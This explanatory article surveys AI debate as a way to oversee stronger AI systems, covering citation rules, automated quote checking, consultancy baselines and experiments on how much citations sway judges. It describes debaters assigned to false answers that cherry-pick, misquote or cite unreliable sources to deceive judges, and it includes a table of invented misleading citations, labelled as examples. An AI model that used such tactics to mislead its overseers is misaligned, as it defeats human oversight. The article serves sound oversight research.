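# Citation requirements and web sources in AI debate

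## How AI debate works and what a citation rule adds

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people, or the weaker AI models, in charge of them. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either picks the winner. Some of the best-known experiments use questions about a single document, but on broader questions the debaters can draw on evidence from anywhere on the web, and the judge has to decide how much to trust their account of it. One response is a citation rule, which requires debaters to name a source that someone else could look up for each factual claim.

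Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Developers often train AI systems on human judgments of their output, and the three wanted a way to keep doing so when the output is too hard for people to judge directly. In their version, both debaters see the question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge then names a winner. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, the best strategy for both is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

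A debate about prime numbers illustrates the mechanism. Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous number, and how many of them lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, Bob picks again, and eventually they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test unaided without ever counting the primes. In theory, if both debaters play perfectly, narrowing disputes in this way lets a judge with limited computing time settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which is roughly the problems a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. If a single system offers answers for the judge to check, the judge can settle only problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify.

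Arguments about the world rarely come down to arithmetic that the judge can check. In another of the 2018 examples, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The dispute has narrowed to one point, as it should, but the judge cannot settle it by reasoning alone, so someone has to look up how long expedited service takes.

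### Consultancy and the false-side win rate

To learn whether the opponent contributes anything, researchers need a comparison without one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as that comparison. A single expert argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge asks questions before choosing an answer. The researchers meant it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that trains a model to produce answers people rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful whether or not its answers are true.

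The false-side win rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks the debater defending the wrong answer. Where one debater defends the right answer, the other defends the wrong one and the judge must choose, it follows directly from the judge's accuracy:

false-side win rate = 1 − judge accuracy

Michael and colleagues ran human debates in which judges were right 84% of the time, so the false side won 16% of the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters and reported 88% accuracy for human judges and 76% for AI judges. The false side therefore won 12% of the time with human judges and 24% with AI judges. People who saw only the question and the two answers were wrong 40% of the time.

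In consultancy, subtracting the judges' accuracy from 100% does not give the rate at which the false side wins. Accuracy is averaged over sessions in which the consultant argued for the right answer and sessions in which the consultant argued for the wrong one, and the false side can win only in the second kind. Judges of human consultants were right 74% of the time overall, but consultants arguing for the wrong answer deceived them 40% of the time, rather than 26%. With GPT-4 as the consultant, overall accuracy was 80%, but judges were right in 87% of the dishonest sessions, so the false side won 13% of them, rather than 20%.

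The measure also works only when the question has a right answer and the debaters take opposite sides. Irving and colleagues allowed both debaters to defend the same answer, and when they do, there may be no false side. Even with careful questions, Michael and colleagues estimated from their debaters' feedback that a perfect judge would have scored about 92.5%, because some official answers were arguable or wrong. Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and law at the Oxford Internet Institute, raised a broader worry in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* that the experiments had clearly right and wrong answers, while many real questions are less clear-cut.

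### One document or the whole web

Michael's and Khan's groups ran closed-text debates, in which debaters argued over a question about a science fiction story that they had read and the judge had not. Debaters could show the judge short excerpts, which software marked as genuine if they matched the text. Michael and colleagues limited quotation to 250 characters a turn, and in human debates their judges saw 3.5% of the story on average.

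This arrangement removes most doubts about sources before the debate begins. Both debaters have the same document, so neither can invent a source, and the story cannot be wrong about its own events. If one debater quotes a line out of context, the other can quote the line that follows. Which evidence the debaters choose still matters, even in a text this short. In 46% of the human debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence.

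Open-domain debate has no set document to quote from. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) used yes-or-no questions written for the study, such as whether artificial sweeteners are linked to cancer. The researchers turned each question into an affirmative and a negative statement, searched Google for both, and found web pages supporting each answer. A debater assigned the wrong side of such a question can therefore quote real pages instead of inventing evidence.

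Irving and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They suggested that debaters could reveal pieces of a web page to a judge who had no time to read it all, and added that debate works only if the revealed material cannot be a lie. In their own experiment, two AI debaters saw an image of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels to an AI judge that could not see the rest. The judge identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels, and 88.9% when the debaters chose the six pixels and had to commit to their answers in advance. This experiment met the condition because a dishonest debater could pick misleading pixels but could not change their colour. An excerpt from a web page offers a weaker guarantee, since the words may be on the page and still be false.

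Results without a hidden text are also less encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) staged debates on ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and did not improve with consultancy. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be due to chance. The human figures are not comparable with those from the story experiments, because the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic.

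Another difference is the way in which the debaters know more than the judge, which Irving raised as a question to Quanta. In the story experiments, they know more because they have read the story. On the open web, the judge could in principle read the same pages, and a citation rule is meant to make use of that by showing the judge where to look.

### Five tests of a citation

Naming a source is a low bar, and a citation that clears it can still go wrong in several ways. An early system called GopherCite shows where the main division lies. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, trained it to answer questions with a quotation from a web page attached, and split the checking into "one mechanical and one human" part. Software guaranteed that the quotation was word for word, and people judged whether it supported the answer.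 Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *LegalCiteTrust*, divided the work more finely for legal research reports. They scored whether each cited authority exists, whether the report describes it faithfully and whether it supports the point at hand, then multiplied the three scores, so that a zero on any of them cancels the rest. Menick and colleagues also discussed two weaknesses that such scores leave out: selective quotation and bad sources. Put together, these give five tests:

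1. The source exists.
2. The quotation is accurate.
3. The passage supports the claim.
4. The passage is representative of the evidence as a whole.
5. The source is reliable.

A program can usually check whether a source exists by looking it up, and whether a quotation is accurate by comparing it with the source's text. Neither check is perfect. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tried to download every page that ten AI search systems had cited, but succeeded for only 58.3% of the addresses. The failures were concentrated on forums and question-and-answer sites that block automated visitors, so a citation is not necessarily fabricated just because a program cannot open the page. Comparing text works only on quotations, so it cannot verify a debater's paraphrase.

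Checking whether a passage supports a claim means reading the passage, and AI models can now do some of this work. Seo and colleagues used a model to grade citations, and its classifications agreed closely with those of human raters. But a supported claim can still be false. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page that reported the company's slogan, which raters accepted as support. On a set of questions designed to lead models to wrong answers, raters found 59.3% of one GopherCite version's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative.

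Representativeness is harder to check, because the citation does not show what evidence the debater left out. Menick and colleagues give the example of a study that looks convincing to anyone who does not know that several others failed to replicate it. The judge must either know the field or rely on the opponent to produce the missing studies, and producing them may not be enough. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave four AI judges claims from a fact-checking collection that has a separate label for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. The judges saw evidence on both sides and were told to use the label in such cases, but they still chose one side on 21.3% to 48.0% of the claims.

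Menick and colleagues thought it unworkable to have a program judge reliability from a list of approved sources, since even Wikipedia contains errors and no list would cover every claim of interest. Seo and colleagues instead used a grid on which panels of specialists had rated how well each type of source suits each subject. A personal blog, for example, may be suitable for a cooking question but not for a medical one. Software can apply the grid, but the ratings rely on human judgment and don't measure the quality of individual pages.

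Each test has to be applied separately, because passing one gives little assurance of passing another. Seo and colleagues graded 761,495 citations to real, accessible pages. Of these, 30.6% distorted the source, 27.1% relied on a type of source unsuited to the subject, and 5.1% used a page whose purpose clashed with the question, such as a promotional page cited for a factual query. All three faults occurred together in 0.42% of citations, the share expected if they were unrelated (0.306 × 0.271 × 0.051).

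### The tests applied to a claim about masks

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used a set of COVID-19 statements for debates. One was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols (fine airborne particles) less well than surgical masks do.

Most of the real evidence favours the claim, but a debater arguing for the false answer can also quote a real experiment. The systematic review *Conservation Practices for Personal Protective Equipment* found that cloth and other homemade masks generally did worse than surgical masks against pathogens that spread by aerosol. For example, in a randomised study in Vietnam, health workers in surgical masks had lower rates of respiratory infection than those in cloth masks. The experiment that supports the false answer was a laboratory test with avian influenza virus, in which homemade masks of polyester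 and kitchen towels blocked 95.15% of the virus and surgical masks blocked 97.14%. Another review, *Efficacy and Use of Cloth Masks*, reports these figures and calls them comparable.

Every citation in the table below is invented, including the sources that "exist" in the example. In the first four rows, the debater argues for the false answer, that cloth masks work just as well.

| Test failed | Invented citation | What is wrong with it |
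|---|---|---|
| The source exists | "Orrin and Vale, *Household Cotton Equals Surgical Filtration*, 2021" | There is no such article. This is a fabricated citation. |
| The quotation is accurate | A hospital report, quoted as finding that cloth masks "blocked no fewer particles" than surgical masks | The report has "blocked fewer particles". The debater added a word. |
| The passage supports the claim | A laboratory paper, quoted correctly: "cloth masks stopped large droplets as well as surgical masks did" | The dispute is about aerosols, and the passage is about large droplets. |
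| The passage is representative | A well-run experiment, quoted correctly, in which cloth masks matched surgical masks against aerosols | Eight equally good experiments found cloth masks worse, and the debater mentions none of them. This is cherry-picking. |
| The source is reliable | A surgical-mask seller's web page, quoted correctly: "cloth masks let through more aerosol than ours" | The seller profits from the statement and publishes no measurements. |

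The citations of the hospital report, with its added word, and the droplet passage are both misattributed, meaning that the source is real but does not say what the debater claims. A text-matching program would catch the added word but miss the problem with the droplet citation. The debater with the true answer cites the mask seller's page, which agrees with most of the evidence and is flawed only because it is unreliable. Since a debater can give a bad citation for a correct answer, the judge cannot tell who is right just by catching one.

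### The two positions

One view is that a citation rule favours the debater with the right answer, who should have more good evidence to cite, while a debater with the wrong answer must either name sources that others can discredit or admit to having none. The opposing view is that citations mostly add authority that nobody tests. The judge trusts a claim more because it has a source but never opens the page, and the debater with the wrong answer can find something on the web to cite as easily as the other can.

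## The case that required citations favour the true side

GopherCite backed its answers with exact quotations, but it also selected which passages to quote. Its designers at the AI company DeepMind suggested adding an opponent to look for evidence that the system had left out. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, had helped propose AI debate four years earlier. The case for a citation rule also combines quotations that someone can check with an opponent who has a reason to check them.

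### GopherCite's quotations

When a user asked a question, GopherCite passed it to Google Search and read the top results. It then wrote up to 64 candidate answers, each with a claim, a page title and a quotation from that page. As it wrote each quotation, software allowed only words that continued an exact passage from the page. Without that constraint, the largest model quoted perfectly about 75% of the time after brief training.

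Menick and colleagues trained a second model on human raters' choices between pairs of answers. This model scored the candidate answers, and GopherCite gave the user the one with the highest score. The raters also judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether its quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. GopherCite's best answers passed both tests 80% of the time on a set of factual questions and 67% of the time on questions that asked for an explanation.

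The scoring model received the quotation but not the rest of the page. Menick and colleagues wanted it to have the same information as a user, but as a result GopherCite's score did not fall when it left out a sentence that undercut its quotation. They warned about cherry-picking and unreliable sources, and also that an answer with a quotation can present one side of a contested question as settled.

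To counter cherry-picking, the GopherCite paper proposes an opponent that, as in debate, searches for evidence against the claim and uses further quotations to show that the original one misleads. An opponent that wins by finding what GopherCite left out has a good reason to look for it. The paper expects debate to help less with contested questions, because an opponent can point out that people disagree, but handling such questions properly would also take research into the social side of the problem.

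The case for a citation rule extends this reasoning. It has three premises: unsourced claims lose their force, the true side has more and better evidence to cite, and opponents will expose bad evidence.

### Claims without a source lose their force

When two debaters disagree about a story that the judge has not read, and neither can quote it, the judge hears two confident accounts and has little basis for choosing between them. Khan and colleagues say that in their experiments, without verified quotes, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which that answer was right. If both debaters have to quote, that debater has no passage to quote for the invented parts. The debater could make up a quotation, but someone can check the text and find that it isn't there. Checking a quotation is much easier than working out which account of the story is true.

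But some true claims don't appear on any page. Menick and colleagues give the example that no US president was ever an AI researcher. To prove this with quotations, a debater would have to go through every president's occupations. In a debate, the judge can instead accept the claim if the opponent fails to name a president who was one. This doesn't work for their other example, that fewer than 30% of Wikipedia's articles about plants contain the word "foam", because no single article could refute it. Khan and colleagues add that powerful models may know things from their training that they can't trace to any source.

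Even in the debates about short stories that Khan and colleagues ran, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations in 26% of the cases where human judges chose the wrong one. A judge should therefore be suspicious of claims without a source, but one who ignores them all will sometimes reject the truth.

### The true side has more to cite

A true answer should fit with everything else that is true, so people who independently study the subject should keep finding evidence for it. A debater with a false answer has to rely on errors, exceptions and passages taken out of context. There may be plenty of these, but they are less likely to agree with one another, and the debater should find it harder to produce more when the judge or opponent asks.

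Khan and colleagues found support for this when they compared debates in which the debaters could present only quotations from the story, only arguments, or both. OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, which served as both debater and judge, judged most accurately when it saw only quotations and least accurately when it saw only arguments. Seeing only quotations would not have helped the judge if the wrong side had been able to find equally good ones. The same pattern appeared in consultancy, where there was no opponent to supply the missing evidence.

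A false claim can also have more citable support on the web than the truth if many people repeat it and nobody bothers to deny it. GopherCite, for example, answered that Red Bull gives you "wings". Few people would write a page explaining that the drink does not make wings grow, so a system that must quote something can find the slogan more easily than a denial. But when asked what percentage of the brain people use, GopherCite correctly answered "all of it", because the myth that people use only 10% is popular enough for others to have written articles debunking it.

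The story debates were a fairly demanding test in this respect. Each question originally had four possible answers, and Khan and colleagues kept the right one and the most plausible wrong one. They recommended these questions to other researchers partly because debaters could find many quotations that made the wrong answer look right. The true side still won most of the debates. But nobody had written the stories to promote the wrong answers, whereas companies and campaigners publish web pages to promote claims that suit them.

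### Opponents have a reason to expose bad evidence

Because only one debater can win, each has a reason to check the other's sources for context that changes the meaning of a quotation and show it to the judge. Debaters who expect this have an incentive to avoid weak citations, which their opponent could use to discredit the rest of their argument.

In the consultancy sessions that Michael and colleagues ran, the consultant faced no opponent. Judges had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant in 52% of the sessions with human consultants that they got wrong. Participants suggested in feedback sessions asking for longer quotations or for parts of the story that the consultant had not mentioned. But they noted that a dishonest consultant, if asked for evidence for the other answer, could say there was none. An opponent who had read the story could have exposed that lie by quoting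 the evidence.

Judges were more accurate with two human debaters than with a human consultant, who argues without an opponent, even though the consultants quoted more. Consultants quoted an average of 402 characters of new material per round, out of an allowance of 500, while the two debaters together quoted 362 out of the same allowance. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges in debates can put more trust in a claim that the opponent fails to refute, even if the debater has not backed it with a quotation.

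However, a debater also gains by discrediting good evidence. In some of the verdicts that judges got wrong, the dishonest debater had convinced them that the honest one was lying. Attacks on evidence help the true side only if good evidence withstands them better than bad evidence does. Quote checking partly protects the honest debater, because a program can refute the accusation that a quotation is fake. But the judge still has to decide whether a quotation is out of context or comes from a biased source.

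### How a program checks a quotation

Khan and colleagues used a simple procedure:

1. The debater places markers around any words that it says come from the story.
2. A program strips the punctuation from the quotation and the story, and changes all capitals to lower case.
3. The program searches the story for exactly the same string of characters.
4. If it finds the string, it labels the quotation verified. If not, it labels the quotation unverified.
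5. The judge reads the arguments with these labels, under instructions to trust only verified quotes.

Human judges saw verified quotes in green and unverified ones in yellow. The debaters saw the labels too, and were instructed to point out, when relevant, that the opponent's argument lacked direct quotations. If a debater left out the markers, the program did not check the words, and the judge was supposed to treat them as unverified.

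Suppose a story contains the sentence "The captain never trusted the pilot, and said so." The procedure would treat these invented quotations as follows:

| Quotation | Label | Is it faithful to the story? |
|---|---|---|
| "never trusted the pilot and said so" | Verified | Yes. The program ignores the missing comma. |
| "the captain did not trust the pilot" | Unverified | Yes, but the debater has changed the wording. |
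| "the captain tried to kill the pilot" | Unverified | No. The debater made it up. |
| "trusted the pilot" | Verified | No. The debater has left out "never". |

An innocent misquotation gets the same label as a fabrication. Radhakrishnan (2023), who ran similar experiments at the AI company Anthropic, accepted this in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. The program used in those experiments applied a "somewhat strict" matching rule and labelled a quotation unverified even if the debater had made a harmless mistake.

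Checking quotations by program can hurt the true side. In one debate that Radhakrishnan reproduces, the question is where one character, Dan, takes another, Blote, and the right answer is a prison. The debater arguing for the prison quotes a passage in which they go through a barred door, but the program labels it unverified. Radhakrishnan does not explain why the match failed. The other debater argues for a time machine factory, and the program verifies all of that debater's quotations. A judge who followed the instructions strictly would have disregarded the best evidence for the right answer.

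Researchers have also varied how much debaters can quote and who can use the checking tool. Michael and colleagues capped the length of quotations. Radhakrishnan set no limit, but planned to add one or penalise long quotations if debaters began copying out the whole passage. The debaters did not do this, and the amount they quoted stayed roughly constant during training. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, gave the checking tool to judges as well as debaters.

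Labelling quotes as verified or unverified is useful only if the judge pays attention to the labels. Khan and colleagues found that their first AI judges believed unverified quotes as readily as verified ones. They rewrote the instructions and tested them on 150 questions by changing the labels in finished debates. The judge's accuracy was high when they relabelled the wrong side's verified quotes as unverified, and low when they did the same to the right side's quotes. The new instructions had made the judge pay attention to the labels, but the relabelled quotes were all genuine, so the test also shows how much harm a mistaken label can do.

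### What the experiments found

In the experiments by Michael and colleagues, 19 people took turns as debaters and judges, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. Each debater could write up to 750 characters a turn, including quotations, and the judge decided when to stop. To reward judges for being accurate, honest about their uncertainty and quick, the researchers scored them with a formula:

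judge's score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

Here *p* is the judge's final probability for the right answer, and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who said 50% at the start and stopped there would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates, which is slightly better than that, and −1.24 with human consultants, so they would have scored better by ignoring the consultant.

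Khan and colleagues used AI debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model standing in for the judge picked the most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds, with up to 150 words per argument. The main human trial had 21 judges and 47 questions, and judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters between rounds.

Radhakrishnan's debaters wrote their arguments without seeing each other's, so they could anticipate objections but not reply to them. Training rewarded the debaters for winning while a judge model learned from the correct answers. On 500 questions held back from training, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A model that saw only the questions and answers stayed at about 67%.

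The table shows the share of questions that judges answered correctly. The last column is for judges who saw the question and the two answers but no arguments.

| Experiment | Debaters or consultants | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | No arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | – |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | – |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
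| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | AI model | 76% | 54% | 48% |
| Radhakrishnan | Claude 2, trained to debate | Claude 2, trained to judge | 77.7% | – | 67.0% |

Debate did better than consultancy in three of the four comparisons. The exception was with GPT-4, where the difference was small and could easily be due to chance. The two GPT-4 debaters together quoted only 127 characters of new material per round, about a third as much as human debaters, and 35% of what they quoted was repetition. A citation rule cannot help much if the debaters don't find good evidence. The advantage with human debaters was only just statistically significant, and remained so after the researchers adjusted for who was judging. It may be mostly real, but some of it could come from how the sessions were organised, since consultancy began months after debate, with a partly different group of people.

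Kenton and colleagues tested whether such results held for other questions. They used 128 questions from each of nine sets. In three sets, debaters could quote from an article that the judge could not see. The other six had no hidden article and covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and general knowledge, and one of them included images. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater, and the judges were that model and three others. Judges reached more accurate verdicts with debate than with consultancy on all nine sets.

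Debate compared less favourably with a judge working alone. On questions with a hidden article, debate helped every judge except the weakest. On text questions without one, it helped GPT-3.5, made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro and made Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate. Judges did best when they could read the article themselves.

Kenton and colleagues also tested models that argued for the answer they had chosen as correct. This setup is closer to how people would use debate than a test that assigns the wrong answer half the time. When a model chose the wrong answer, judges were much more likely to notice the error if it faced an opponent than if it argued alone as a consultant. But an opponent also made judges somewhat less likely to accept a right answer.

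Results with AI debaters may make the true side look stronger than it is. Developers train their models to be honest, and Khan and colleagues found that models often conceded when told to defend a wrong answer, so the researchers revised their instructions to make this less common. The AI systems in all these experiments also date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are far more capable. The human debates are better evidence of what happens when a skilled debater tries hard to win with a false answer.

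### Whether the quotations made the difference

None of these experiments isolates the effect of quote checking. Consultants could use checked quotations too, so the gap between debate and consultancy measures the value of an opponent. Comparing question sets with and without an article does not isolate the effect either, because the article both let debaters quote and gave them information the judge lacked, which left more for debate to add.

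In the closest test, Khan and colleagues took quotations away and the judge became less accurate. But the debaters lost the ability to quote at the same time as the judge lost the labels, so the judge might have done worse because nobody was checking the evidence or because there was less of it. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to let debaters quote as usual but leave the quotations unchecked. They would need to hold new debates rather than remove labels from old ones, since debaters who know that nobody is checking may invent more.

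There is better evidence that judges relied on the quotations. Khan and colleagues surveyed their human judges during the early trials, and 13 of the 16 who replied said they mostly used quotations to decide. The judges' errors are consistent with this. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong in the main trial, the debater with the right answer had chosen quotations poorly. Often this debater did not use a line from the story that would have settled the question. Unverified quotations from this debater did not contribute to any of these errors.

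In the GopherCite tests, Menick and colleagues paired the same correct answers, taken from an existing set of questions, with different passages from Wikipedia. Raters found 83.5% of the answers plausible and supported when a person had picked the passage. The figure fell to 51.3% with the sentence whose wording best matched the question and answer, 19.1% with the first sentence of the article and 3.5% with a random sentence. A debater with the right answer can therefore still lose by failing to find the passage that shows it.

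Better debaters should make this mistake less often, but they should also defend wrong answers better. In a tournament among 20 AI debaters, Khan and colleagues found that the advantage of having the right answer grew as debaters became more persuasive. Stronger debaters also used more verified quotes and fewer fake ones. Kenton and colleagues found that the advantage of the right answer grew only slightly with skill on questions with an article, and they found no clear trend on questions without one. When debaters have a text to quote, more skill has so far helped the true side at least as much as the false side, but the effect may be small.

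### What changes on the open web

Michael and colleagues expect debates on open-ended questions to need links to web pages. Khan and colleagues also think useful debates will rest on evidence people can verify, such as quotations from trusted sources, but they leave open whether their results will hold when debaters draw on something as large as the scientific literature.

The stories in the experiments by Michael and colleagues averaged 27,700 characters, and both debaters could read them in full. If one debater claimed that nothing in the story contradicted a quotation and the other could not find anything that did, the claim was probably true. On the web, the opponent may never have seen the page and cannot read everything else on the subject. A failure to reply might mean that there is no good reply, or that the opponent did not find one in time. This weakens the proposal to accept a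 negative claim when nobody produces a counterexample. A page may also have changed since the debater quoted it, which is a related problem for the checking program.

The instruction to trust verified quotes also becomes risky, since a web page, unlike a story, can be wrong about its subject. The AI judges tested by Khan and colleagues relied heavily on the labels after the change in instructions, and a similar judge might take a verified label as a sign that the claim itself is true. A safer label would read "these words appear on this page", with separate instructions on how to assess the source.

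A web debater also has a practically endless supply of pages to quote, whereas a debater in Radhakrishnan's experiment had only the passage. Limiting the length of quotations would reduce how much the judge has to read, but the debater could still search thousands of pages for the few lines that best support a wrong answer. The opponent would then have to read enough of the same material to show that those lines were unrepresentative.

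## The case that citations persuade without being checked

Even when an opponent has read enough to know that a quotation misleads, the judge usually hasn't read the page and has to decide whom to believe. The case against relying on a citation rule is that a citation makes a claim more believable just by being there and few readers open the source, so a debater with the wrong answer gains about as much from citing as a debater with the right one.

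Researchers who study chatbots and AI search engines have argued for the first two premises. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, describe references as a "veneer of rigor" that creates trust even when the links are bad. Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2024), in *Search Engines in an AI Era*, reported that users thought AI systems were adding citations to make their answers look legitimate. One participant said, "I'll just see that there is a source. That's it. I don't verify it." None of these researchers was writing about debate, so the third premise is an inference from their findings, and it depends on how closely a debate judge resembles a chatbot user.

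### What a citation adds by being there

If citations persuade people only because people look them up, an irrelevant citation should not increase trust. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested this on 303 people in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. Each participant asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. The citations were plain numbers that showed a web address when the participant moved the cursor over them. For 87 of the 197 people who saw citations, the researchers took the addresses from other participants' questions, so an answer about the distance to the Moon might cite a page about gardening.

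Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could be due to chance, so citations beyond the first seem to add little.

Ding and colleagues' figures don't clearly support their conclusion that even random citations raised trust. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, they estimated that citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and that random ones raised it by 0.27 points less. The remaining gain of about 0.13 may be due to chance, since both estimates have standard errors of about 0.09.

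The loss of 0.27 is also puzzling. Participants saw only a number unless they moved the cursor over a citation, so they couldn't tell whether the source was relevant, and in nine answers out of ten they didn't check. To pull the average down by 0.27, random citations would have had to lower scores by nearly three points in the answers that people did check, yet those answers still averaged 7.55. Part of the loss probably comes from differences between participants, since each saw only one kind of citation. The experiment is therefore good evidence that citations raise trust, but weak evidence on how much relevance matters.

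Li and Aral ran a larger experiment with 4,927 American adults. Everyone read the same nine answers from Google's AI to questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines, and 785 people also saw the references. On a seven-point scale, references raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share the answer by 0.12.

For seven of the questions, the researchers also made a faulty version of the answer by replacing one reference with a dead link (five answers) or a link to an irrelevant page (two answers). Participants who saw references got the faulty version of three answers and trusted those answers 0.02 points less, a difference that could be chance. People spent longest on the first answer they saw, but trusted it no less when it contained a bad link. The test was mild because only one reference per answer was bad and people could discover a dead link only by clicking on it.

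Google's AI had also made a mistake of its own. In an answer on how governments fight inflation, it recommended higher spending and lower taxes, which are ways to fight deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". The title was enough to reveal the error, yet inflation was one of only three topics on which showing people the references clearly raised their trust in the answer.

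In both experiments, people rated one answer at a time. A debate judge has to choose between two, as do the users of Search Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed AI systems and vote for the answer they prefer. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, analysed more than 12,000 of these votes with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength and predicts the winner from the difference. They added features of the answers, such as the number of citations:

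log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + β × (difference in citations)

The difference in citations is on a standardised scale, and a positive coefficient (β) means that answers with more citations tend to win. The coefficient for the total number of citations was 0.21. For about 800 conversations, the researchers also had an AI model read the cited pages and label each citation as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so a one-unit increase in either on the standardised scale multiplied the odds of winning by about 1.3 (e^0.29 ≈ 1.34 and e^0.27 ≈ 1.31). Contradicting citations had no clear effect.

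These figures are correlations, and something else about the answers could explain them. For example, users also preferred longer answers, which have room for more citations of every kind. In some of the irrelevant citations, the source was on a related subject or the claim went slightly beyond the source, so a user might have accepted them even after reading the page. But users did respond to the kind of source, tending to vote against answers that cited Wikipedia and for answers that cited technology sites, blogs and social media. A reader can see a website's name without opening it, so these preferences are compatible with very little checking.

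Two newer studies found less effect from citations, or even the opposite. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about gardening, physics or medicine. The screenshot included source icons under the answer, a statement of the chatbot's confidence, both or neither. Participants who saw only source icons rated the answer's accuracy at 3.79 out of 5, the highest of any group, but the differences between groups could be chance. A sample this large should have revealed any large effect from the mere presence of a source. However, an icon is a weaker signal than a citation attached to a particular claim, and participants couldn't click on the icons.

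The participants were also poor at recognising errors. They rated correct answers at 3.78 for accuracy and incorrect ones at 3.63, even though the errors included watering a snake plant every day and starting a blood pressure drug at five times the right dose. Debate judges are in the same position as these participants, because people who can hardly tell a right answer from a wrong one have to rely on something else.

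Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, studied experts instead of the general public. In their larger dataset, 102 researchers compared pairs of AI answers to scientific questions and could open the cited papers. These experts preferred answers with fewer citations. When one answer's lead in citations grew by one standard deviation, its chance of being preferred fell by 3.5 percentage points. But they slightly favoured answers that spread their citations over more sources.

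In a smaller dataset of 169 comparisons, experts penalised answers whose numbered citations didn't match the reference list. A one-standard-deviation increase in these mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 percentage points. This counts against the idea that citations impress everyone regardless of quality. But it doesn't show that the experts checked what the sources said, because a reader can spot a mismatch without opening the sources.

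The experiments on the general public suggest that a citation increases trust slightly. The gain was about 0.4 points on Ding and colleagues' ten-point scale and under 0.1 on Li and Aral's seven-point scale. An effect of this size would decide only close debates, but a skilled debater arguing for the wrong answer may be able to keep a debate close.

### How many readers open a source

The second premise concerns the checking rate, the share of citations, or of answers with citations, for which a reader opens or otherwise inspects a source. Researchers measure it in different ways. Ding and colleagues counted a check whenever a participant moved the cursor over a citation, which showed the source's web address but not the page itself. Participants did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, and 42% of participants did it at least once. That share was 58% among people who saw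 five citations per answer and 25% among those who saw one, perhaps partly because the cursor is more likely to cross one of five citations by accident.

Participants gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues had predicted this from the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that to trust someone is to stop monitoring them, which implies that doubt leads people to check. Checking could also have lowered trust, if people disliked what they found, but the experiment provides little evidence of this. After looking at a random citation, participants trusted the chatbot's later answers as much as before, so some evidently looked at an irrelevant web address without drawing any conclusion from it.

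In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) gave participants a task closer to a judge's than that of a merely curious chatbot user, who has little reason to check references. They had 12 undergraduates question nine AI systems and evaluate the accuracy of the answers. The researchers didn't mention the references, so that any checking would be the students' own idea. Students clicked on references most often with ChatGPT, and then only about 12% of the time. They were still satisfied with most of the answers, including those from systems whose references the researchers had rated as inaccurate. With only 12 students, the exact rates mean little, but they were low on all nine systems.

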